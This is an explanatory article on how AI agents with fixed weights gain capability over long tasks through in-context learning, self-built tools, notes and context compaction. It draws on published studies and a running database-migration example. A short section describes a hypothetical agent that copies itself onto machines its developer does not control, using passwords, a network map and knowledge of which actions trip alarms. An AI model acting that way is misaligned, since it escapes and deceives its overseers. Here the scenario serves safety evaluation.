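# How AI agents gain capability during long tasks through self-built tools, memory and in-context learning

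## What does it mean for an agent to improve while its weights stay fixed?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, such as running a command on a computer, sees the result, and acts again until the task ends. How the model responds depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. An agent can still get better at a job while doing it. Suppose a company gives an agent three days to move an old billing system to a new database. On the first day, the agent misreads the dates in the oldest records, compares tables row by row, and twice overwrites its own work. By the third day, it has notes on the odd records and a script that compares two tables in seconds, and it saves a copy before each step. It works faster and makes fewer mistakes than on the first day, with the same weights.

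A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during use. Any information it uses about this particular billing system must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This text includes the instructions, recent commands and their results, and any file the agent has just opened. In-context learning is a change in what the model can do that comes from this text alone. The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

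A tool is a program the agent can call, like the script that compares tables. A skill is a stored procedure for a class of tasks, written as instructions and often accompanied by code, such as a general guide to migrating old databases. Persistent memory, like the file of notes, is information that outlasts one context window or session and that the agent can read later. An artifact is anything the agent makes and keeps for later use, including changes to its own scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" more broadly, for any named and reusable update to an agent, even one stored in the weights.

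The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite, though Ren and colleagues recount that it relied heavily on a human user to discard the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would raise its expected reward. Language models made the idea much easier to put into practice because notes, instructions and programs are all text, which the models can read and write.

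### Notation, and what counts as a change

Write $M$ for the frozen model and $I_t$ for its artifact inventory at time $t$, that is, all the tools, skills, notes and scaffold changes the agent has accumulated by then. $S(M, I_t)$ is the agent's performance on some stated task when it works with that inventory. The gain since the start is

$$\Delta S = S(M, I_t) - S(M, I_0).$$

The context matters too, since two runs with the same model and inventory can score differently if only one has already read the relevant file. Improvement with fixed weights therefore means that $S$ rises because the inventory or the context changes while $M$ stays fixed.

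By the third day the billing system is also half migrated, which makes the remaining work easier but doesn't mean the agent has improved. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the product of a task from the reusable parts of the agent. Repairing a faulty program changes the product, but the agent changes only if it keeps something drawn from experience and uses it in later work. A note that it never reopens does not count. Zhou and colleagues also require the reuse to help, which has to be shown by comparing the agent with how it was before the update. The two categories can overlap in practice. For example, a set of tests that the agent writes for the customer is part of the product, but it also becomes a reusable artifact once the agent relies on it to check its own next step.

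The two surveys disagree about changes that last only as long as the context window. Ren and colleagues define an agent as its model parameters and scaffold. They treat the temporary text and plans that it discards when a job ends as a separate execution state, so adapting to that text is not self-improvement on their definition. Zhou and colleagues count any retained update that the agent reuses, even within a single continuing task. A developer who wants a product that improves month by month has good reason to prefer the narrower definition. Anyone who wants to know what an agent could do on the third day of a job needs the wider one, and probably one wider still, because even temporary abilities affect what the agent can do during the job.

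### Where the gain comes from

Part of what the agent has on day three is information about its surroundings, for example that dates in this company's oldest records put the day before the month. Training could not have supplied that fact because the records are private, so even a far more capable model would have to discover it. Such information can be very useful for the current task but of almost no use at another company.

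The comparison script is an instrument for a task the model does badly unaided. A language model that compares ten thousand rows by reading them will probably make a mistake that a short program would not. The model could have written the script in the first hour, but its comparisons became more reliable only once the script existed. The gain depends on the model and the script together, and is lost if somebody deletes the script.

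An agent that starts saving a copy before each step is making better use of ability the model already had, because it could always have done this and has gained no new fact or tool. Scores alone don't show whether a gain came from this source or another. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) had frozen models play board games over many rounds and let them keep Python tools, written strategies and notes from one round to the next. Its rules counted an unfinished game as a loss, for instance when a player used up its allowed model calls, so an agent that left itself a note to decide faster could win more games without understanding chess any better.

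The distinction affects testing. Evaluators refine prompts and scaffolds to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. Good elicitation can reveal unused ability at the start, and evaluators can also give the model decent tools. Facts about an environment the agent has not yet entered are harder to provide. Evaluators can invent plausible facts and put them in the context, but the result then depends on how good those inventions are.

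Retraining differs because it changes $M$. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and compute-intensive, with stable effects across everything the model does. They describe scaffold updates as faster, easier to undo and more dependent on context. An artifact helps only when the scaffold makes it available and the model uses it.

Using more computation on a single problem, by reasoning for longer or making fifty attempts and keeping the best, may well raise a model's score, but the model begins the next problem with nothing new. An experimenter can separate this effect from improvement that carries over by giving $M$ with $I_0$ and $M$ with $I_t$ the same unseen problem and the same budget. This comparison still doesn't account for the computation used to make the artifacts. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not separate the gains due to experience from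 those due to the computation used to build artifacts.

### How long a gain lasts

The shortest-lived gains arise within one context window. The billing agent sees a command fail and avoids it for the rest of the afternoon, but saves nothing outside the window. The improvement lasts only as long as the error message, or something the agent wrote about it, stays in the window.

A three-day task can produce far more text than an agent's context window holds. An episode is one continuous attempt at a task, from a set starting state to its end, and a long episode spans many context windows. The agent can carry information from one window to the next only in a summary or in the notes and tools it has saved. If it keeps poor notes, it may start the second day knowing less than it did at the end of the first.

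Other gains carry over from one episode to the next. Singh and colleagues call a series of runs of one frozen model a "lineage" when each run inherits the artifacts of the runs before it. Every game in their experiments begins with a fresh context, and neither the conversation nor temporary files survive, so a later player can benefit from earlier games only through $I_t$, which the same model revises between rounds. The players are like a series of new employees with the same education who never meet and know their predecessors only through a shared drive.

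An agent that improves on one of these time scales may not improve on another. It may adapt quickly within a context window but fail to write down what it learned, and a note that helped in one episode can mislead it in the next if conditions have changed.

### Why the question has become practical

This mattered little while agents could manage only short tasks, because a tool takes time to write and a short task leaves little time to benefit from it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and defined a model's horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a 50% success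 rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time, then finding where the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These hours measure how long a task would take a skilled person, so 27 hours is more than three working days, but an agent may take much less or much more time.

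The 27-hour figure is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's older tasks as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for those were more often guessed than measured. METR has since added longer tasks, but the human times remain uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. Even 12 hours is long enough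 for a tool built early in a task to save as much time as it took to build.

Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which suggests that the more recent doublings reflect real increases in capability.

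Progress is less clear on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Still, the ratings rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Weak judgment probably limits self-improvement too, since an agent that can't tell a good result from a poor one has little basis for deciding which notes and tools to keep. The time horizon can't be used to test this, because it counts completed tasks regardless of whether the agent improved along the way or was good enough from the start.

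### When the AI is the actor

Many threat models in AI safety concern a person who uses a model to do harm and who carries the plan, notes and tools from one session to the next. In others, the AI itself is the actor. For example, an agent might try, unasked, to run copies of itself on computers that its developer does not control. It would have to complete a harm pathway, the ordered steps that lead to the harm, and it would start each step with whatever it had gained from the earlier ones. By the time it needs to keep a hidden server running, it might have a map of the network, working passwords, scripts it has tested on those machines, and a record of what set off an alarm.

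A test that starts the agent on a clean machine measures $S(M, I_0)$. The harm comes at the end of the pathway, so it depends on $S(M, I_t)$ at some late $t$, on steps the test may never have reached (measuring success rates along a pathway is a separate problem). Singh and colleagues observe that most agent evaluations look at a fixed point in time, and their results give an idea of how misleading a starting score can be. In their harder chess setting, GPT-5.6 Sol began near zero out of 100. After about twenty rounds of revising its own artifacts, it averaged about 37 in games whose records it had never been able to study.

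The inventory can also make an agent worse. The same GPT-5.6 Sol fell from a mean score of about 570 to about 420 in NetHack, a long dungeon game. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until a mistake in making a tool cut its score sharply in the final round. Both the direction and size of the change from first score to last thus vary with the model and the task, so an assessor cannot account for it by adding a standard margin to every result.

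## How does a model learn from its own context during a task?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Every token in the context window can affect the next prediction. When the billing agent's context window contains a failed import and an error message about month 23, the model becomes more likely to write code that reads the day first. Training on a large amount of varied text produced weights that use whatever the context contains, so nobody had to program this adjustment for dates or billing systems.

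OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made in-context learning widely known. OpenAI tested the model on each task under three conditions: with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example added (one-shot), and with as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-3's F1 score, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, was 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. The first example raised the score more than all the others together. It may have helped mainly by showing what an answer should look like, in which case the model was making better use of an ability it already had. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, though GPT-3 still struggled with some tasks.

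### Continuing a pattern from earlier in the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process each token in a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a "query" at the current token and compares it with a "key" at every earlier token. It then passes on a mixture of "values" from those tokens, giving the best matches the most weight.

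*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a pair of heads that together continue a pattern seen earlier. For example, if each word is one token, a model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has to predict what follows the second "cat".

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
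2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query at the second "cat" that matches positions preceded by "cat". It puts most of its attention on "sat".
3. The induction head copies what it found there, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead it to predict "on". The rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised in training. They also found that these heads can match tokens that are similar but not identical, which might let a model follow the form of an example without repeating its words.

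Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and found that induction heads formed early, at the same point that in-context learning improved sharply. When they altered the architecture so that the heads could form sooner or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off removed most in-context learning, but for large models their evidence was correlational.

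Later studies reached different conclusions about how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance when researchers disabled all their induction heads, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. The task was predicting synthetic token sequences, which suits induction heads well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which appear to carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. It found little overlap between the two groups, and the function vector heads were the ones driving in-context learning.

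### A step of gradient descent inside attention

Other researchers have studied whether attention can do something closer to training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures a model's error on some examples, then moves each weight a small step to reduce that error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can produce the result of one such step on examples in its context without changing its own weights. Their proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that normally turns match scores into positive shares that add up to one.

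Small numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the context contains two examples, $(x_1, y_1) = (1, 2)$ and $(x_2, y_2) = (2, 4)$, and the query is $x_q = 3$. The model to be fitted is $\hat{y} = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. The summed squared error is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and its slope at $w = 0$ is $(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2 = -10$. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight to $0 - 0.2 \times (-10) = 2$. The prediction for the query is then $2 \times 3 = 6$.

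For the attention layer, let each $x_i$ be a key, each $y_i$ a value and $x_q$ the query, and let the layer scale its output by 0.2. It computes

$$0.2 \times (2\times 1\times 3 + 4\times 2\times 3) = 0.2 \times 30 = 6.$$

The answers agree because $\left(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\right)x_q = \eta\sum_i y_i (x_i x_q)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient descent first works out the bracket on the left, which is the new weight. Attention multiplies each example by the query first and adds up the results, so the weight 2 never exists anywhere in the network. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so in their formula the same step has size 0.4.)

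One step reaches the exact answer here only because the step size, 0.2, equals $1/(1^2 + 2^2)$. If the second example were (3, 6), which fits the same rule $y = 2x$, the same step size would give a weight of 4 and a prediction of 12. The layer's weights fix the step size, so training must find one that works well on average. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on many small regression problems and found that the layers made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. Deeper stacks did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the shape of the error curve.

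This shows that attention can learn a rule from examples, and that training can produce this ability in small networks on clean numerical data. It is much less certain that a large language model does the same when it reads an error log, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of the process. Similar outputs can't settle the question either, because *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar known cases. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the mechanism is still an open question.

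### Context as an implicit weight update

A result from 2025 applies to ordinary attention as well. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into a second network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Write $a_0$ for the attention output without the context and $a_C$ for the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that removing the context and changing the weights can give exactly the same result:

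$$(W + \Delta W)\,a_0 = W a_C, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a_0)\,a_0^{T}}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}.$$

If all the quantities were single numbers, with $W = 3$, $a_0 = 2$ and $a_C = 5$, then $\Delta W$ would be $3 \times 3 \times 2 / 4 = 4.5$. Multiplying the changed weight, 7.5, by 2 gives 15, the same as multiplying the original weight, 3, by 5. The model behaves as if its weights had changed, but the stored weights stay the same.

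The equation holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it isn't evidence by itself that the model has learned anything useful. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on small transformers doing linear regression. Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit updates with fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples, and found that the two reduced error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the mathematics to later blocks and more realistic architectures, but leaves large models to future work.

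The update also depends on the token the model is processing, so a context does not correspond exactly to one fixed set of new weights.

### From a few examples to hundreds

GPT-3's context window limited it to a few dozen examples of most tasks. Longer windows let researchers try hundreds or thousands, which is called many-shot learning. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on data from the same source. Accuracy rose almost as much when each example could attend only to nearby examples and only the final question could attend to all of them. This suggests that the models were mostly finding relevant examples and copying their labels rather than combining many examples into a general rule.

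That study and others like it focused on tasks such as sorting messages into categories. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), Chung, Liu and colleagues gave models up to 128 problems with full worked solutions, which are closer to what an agent has to learn from. Models without a reasoning mode often got worse as the number of examples grew, even Llama 3.3 with its 70 billion weights. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly improved. Between 16 and 128 examples, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry, while the stronger GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76%. On questions about detective stories, GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 85.7%, but Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

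To test whether the models used the steps of the solutions, the researchers kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 128 examples, Qwen3-14B then scored 70.6% instead of 73.1%, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% instead of 67.0%. The steps therefore mattered, but much of the benefit of extra examples came from something else, since the larger model kept about half of its gain and the smaller model kept most of its gain.

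The order of the examples also mattered, and it mattered more with more examples. Arranging 64 geometry examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%. An agent's own history isn't arranged this way, because it records events in the order they happened.

Chung and colleagues also let models write their own example solutions. These worked better than solutions supplied with the data or written by a stronger model, even when some of the self-written solutions had wrong final answers. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style. The advantage was smaller for the more capable models.

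### Learning from scores

An agent on an unfamiliar job usually has no worked solutions, but it can often tell how well an attempt went. Reinforcement learning normally uses scores for attempts, called rewards, to adjust a model's weights. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used rewards but left the model's weights unchanged. After each attempt at a problem, their program added the attempt and its numerical score to the prompt and asked the model for another. In one version, the program alternated between asking for an attempt unlike any earlier one and asking for the best answer the model could give based on the earlier attempts.

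One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as $(10-4)\times(13-9)$. GPT-4.1 made the attempts and scored them, without access to the right answers. The method solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts per problem. Fifty independent attempts per problem solved 49%, and two methods in which the model criticised its own answers in words solved 47% and 44%. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so these figures overstate how reliable a single attempt would be.

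Trying many different answers doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers asked only for new answers and withheld the scores, the model did much worse. It also did worse with all scores set to zero or with only the last three attempts in view. In another test, a model had to reconstruct the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended. Repeated sampling soon stopped helping, but with scores the results kept improving over 200 rounds. Here the scores gave the model information its weights could not have contained.

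The advantage was less consistent on mathematics competitions. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, the method solved 80% of problems from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, while one of the self-criticism methods solved 83%. A model that already tries and rejects ideas within one answer may gain less from a list of earlier attempts.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks from rewards, but learning was unstable and the models were poor at drawing conclusions from their errors. On the mechanism, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proved that attention can weight past attempts by their scores, much as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm does. The match is exact only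 under simplifying conditions, as with the regression result.

### Reusing successful attempts

The scores in the Game of 24 helped the model only with the current problem, and nothing carried over to the next. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested whether experience can help an agent with new tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with 4 to 18 human-written examples. Whenever it succeeded at a training task, the program stored the full record of its plan, observations, reasoning and actions. At each decision in a later task, the program looked up the 6 or 10 most similar records and put them in the context.

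The researchers used three environments: ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores by typing commands; InterCode-SQL, where it queries databases; and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones. The table gives average success on test tasks.

| Examples available | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| With the agent's own successes added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
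| Own successes, after selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Human-written only, best of three attempts | 92% | 80% | 64% |

Stored experience therefore helped about as much as one or two extra attempts at every task. This is useful when a second attempt is impossible, such as when a failed command locks the agent out. On ALFWorld, it also raised GPT-4o-mini to the level of the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human-written examples alone. Most of the gain came from the first 100 training tasks, which brought the agent to 84%. The next 3,400 added only five points.

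The same procedure produced collections of quite different quality, because early successes influence later attempts, which then become examples themselves. Some records of successful attempts also contained bad decisions that had not caused failure, and the agent was liable to repeat them. The selection in the third row of the table addresses both problems. The program kept five collections and occasionally replaced the worst with a copy of the best. It also rated each record by how often tasks succeeded when the agent had that record in its context, and kept the highest-rated record for each training task.

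This required a supply of similar tasks and a clear indication of whether each attempt succeeded. The billing agent has neither on its first day, though it may create something like them by rehearsing the migration on a small copy of the database. Sarukkai and colleagues also discarded every failed attempt, because it is hard to tell which step caused the failure. An agent in the middle of a long task still has its failed attempts in its context, whether or not they are useful.

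### Why more context can make a model worse

If each step of a task succeeds with the same probability $p$ and the agent never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this calculation but shows that $p$ doesn't stay constant. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each short word. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet without intermediate reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew.

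The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. A model trained to produce likely continuations tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake, and larger models were no less prone to this. Failed attempts helped in the Game of 24, where each was shown with a low score, but the running-total history didn't mark wrong sums as wrong.

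Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier errors. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could carry out 432. A model can easily avoid arithmetic errors by working carefully from the last total. The running-total task doesn't test whether models can recover from mistaken beliefs about the environment, such as a wrong guess about why a command failed. Those are probably harder to recover from, because the model may base later reasoning on them.

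A longer context can lower a model's accuracy even when the text contains no errors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts of a problem at the beginning of the prompt and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy still fell when the irrelevant text was replaced with blank space or masked so that the model could not attend to it.

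The effect varied greatly among larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on a set of school mathematics problems and Gemini gained 6. Claude 3.5 lost 6 on the same problems but 68 on multiple-choice questions. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) also found that performance became less reliable with longer inputs in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma, which published the report, sells a database for retrieving text and benefits if developers keep contexts short. Current agents complete far longer jobs than any of these models could, so the sizes of the drops probably don't apply to them. In one remedy from Du and colleagues that is still easy to try, the model first repeats the relevant facts and then answers from a short prompt containing only those. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%.

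### What a summary leaves out

A long task eventually fills the model's context window. The usual response is compaction, where the scaffold asks the model to summarise the history and then replaces the history with the summary. Most popular agents do this, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users after a compaction that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, and what the model keeps can differ from one run to the next.

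Each summary also builds on the last. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the process as a recursion, which in simplified form is

$$M_t = C(M_{t-1}, H_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the summary after the $t$-th compaction, $H_t$ is the work done since the previous one and $C$ is the act of summarising. The agent has no other record of $H_t$ in its context. A fact from the first morning has to survive every later compaction, and if its chance each time were 90%, it would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten.

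The model must choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *KVMem* (2026) argues more generally that because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can have the same summary, and an agent that holds only the summary can't tell which of them took place. Suppose the billing agent has found that the oldest records put the day first, except those from one branch office. "Old records put the day first" is a fair summary of that history, but also of one with no exception. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that summaries tend to lose exceptions and exact figures first. The agent wouldn't notice the loss, because nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the summary alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues.

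Compaction can also drop restrictions on how to do the work. A user may say once, at the start, that the agent must never write to the live database, and hours may pass before the instruction matters. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced a test of whether an agent still has such constraints after compaction and whether it obeys them. Failing this test would be more serious than forgetting a date format, because the agent would be less safe but still as capable.

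Keeping selected parts of the history can work better than keeping all of it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that selects old messages relevant to the latest request, along with the messages they depend on, and keeps their original wording. On code-writing tasks whose requirements emerge over a conversation, it improved accuracy by 19.8 and 41.2 points over keeping the full history. On a separate software benchmark, it roughly halved the amount of old text in the context with about the same quality of work. An agent can get part of this benefit by itself if it writes exact details to a file before its context window fills. Compaction leaves the file unchanged, but the file only helps if the summary still mentions it.

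## What does an agent gain by writing its own tools?

Notes survive compaction, but the model still has to read them and follow them correctly. A program also survives, and the computer runs it the same way however full the context window is. Once the billing agent has saved its comparison script, it only needs to remember that the script exists and how to call it, not how to compare two tables.

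### The tool-making cycle

The full cycle has six steps, though agents often skip some of them.

1. The agent notices an operation that it repeats or keeps getting wrong. The billing agent has compared three pairs of tables by reading them, and it missed a row in one.
2. It writes a program for the operation and leaves the parts that vary as inputs. Here those are the names of the two tables.
3. It tests the program on cases with known answers, such as a copy of a table in which it has changed one amount and deleted one row.
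4. It saves the program where it will find it again, with a line on how to use it.
5. From then on it calls the program and reads only the result.
6. If the program crashes or gives a suspicious result, the agent repairs it and tests it again, this time including the case that failed.

### Fewer chances to go wrong

Suppose comparing two tables without the script takes 20 actions, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If any mistake spoils the comparison, the agent completes one comparison with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$ and five in a row with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. With a tested script that works 99% of the time, it completes all five with probability $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. The model is no more careful than before, but the script reduces the number of steps that can fail from 100 to five.

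This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Capable agents catch many of their own mistakes, so 13% is probably too low for them. The script's failures also tend to cluster. If it misreads the dates from one branch office, it will misread them every time, even when it is run again. An agent reading the rows itself might get them right on a second attempt.

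*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent doing everyday computer tasks through the screen, one click or keystroke at a time, with programs that models wrote from records of its successful runs. The programs needed a model only to pick out details such as names and dates from each request. On 180 matched tasks in Android apps, the programs succeeded 178 times and the agent 157 times. One calendar program worked on all 30 of its inputs, while the agent succeeded on 14. The comparison includes only programs that had passed a test, so it leaves out failed attempts to write one.

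### When a tool pays for itself

A tool costs something to make and then saves something at each use. It has paid for itself after $n$ uses when

$$n > \frac{\text{cost of making the tool}}{\text{cost of solving unaided} - \text{cost of using the tool}}.$$

The billing agent might spend 60,000 tokens writing and testing its script. If a comparison uses 8,000 tokens without the script and 500 with it, the right-hand side is $60{,}000 / 7{,}500 = 8$, so the script saves tokens overall from the ninth comparison onwards.

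The programs that worked in Ming and colleagues' tests repaid their cost after 2 to 16 uses, but only 11 of 20 attempts produced a working program. Failures could be expensive because the model kept trying to repair the program. With one model, DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt cost 1,701,000 tokens and the median successful one 259,000, although these were attempts at different tasks. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of obtaining one working program is

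$$C + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) C_{\text{fail}},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a successful attempt and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of a failed one. With those two medians and an even chance of success, this comes to 1.96 million tokens, more than seven times the cost of the successful attempt alone. A program can also stop working when someone updates the app it controls. If that has a 10% chance of happening at each use, the program lasts ten uses on average, too few to repay the costliest of these programs.

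*AgentProofBench* (2026) reports similar figures for programs that check a web agent's work: they saved as much as it took to make them after a median of 10 or 12 uses, depending on the model. Whether a tool is worth making also depends on which resource matters more. In one experiment in *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026), making tools cut token use to 26% of its level without them but raised the time that the processors were busy to 186%. An agent that is short of time may therefore do better without a tool, even if the tool would save tokens.

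### Programs that outperform their authors

A program can also find answers that the model which wrote it could not reach by reasoning. For example, an agent might need the smallest number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. A few lines of code can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until they reach 23, which meets all three conditions. The model only has to specify what counts as a solution. With larger numbers, the search might take many thousands of steps. A computer can run them in a fraction of a second, but a model reasoning in text would have to get every step right.

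Cai, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems of this kind in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023). It solved none of them when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and all of them when it used a Python function it had written itself.

"Large Language Models as Tool Makers" divided the work between two models. Making a tool is harder than using one but has to happen only once for each type of task, so GPT-4 made the tools and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo used them. GPT-4 wrote a general function from three solved problems and tested it on three more. It then passed the function to GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples of how to turn a question into a function call. With these tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 19% to 100% at finding meeting times that suited everyone, and from 20% to 92% at completing sequences of brackets. GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much per call,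 so the savings were large. GPT-3.5 Turbo was poor at making tools itself. It failed all five attempts on three of the six tasks, mainly because its functions fit the examples too closely.

Answering without code is a weak baseline for judging self-built tools, because a model can also search and calculate with throwaway code written for each problem. *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares tool-making with throwaway code. In CREATOR, the model writes a general tool, decides how to apply it to the problem, runs the code and corrects any errors. On competition mathematics, ChatGPT scored 38% with reasoning in words, 54% with throwaway code that it could correct, and 60% with CREATOR. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from using code at all, and the rest came from organising the code as a tool.

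Qian and colleagues also tested reuse, with 100 sets of three problems that shared a method but had different settings. Reusing a tool from one problem on the others raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.3%. They reused only tools that had given the correct answer, but an agent at work often can't verify whether its answer is correct.

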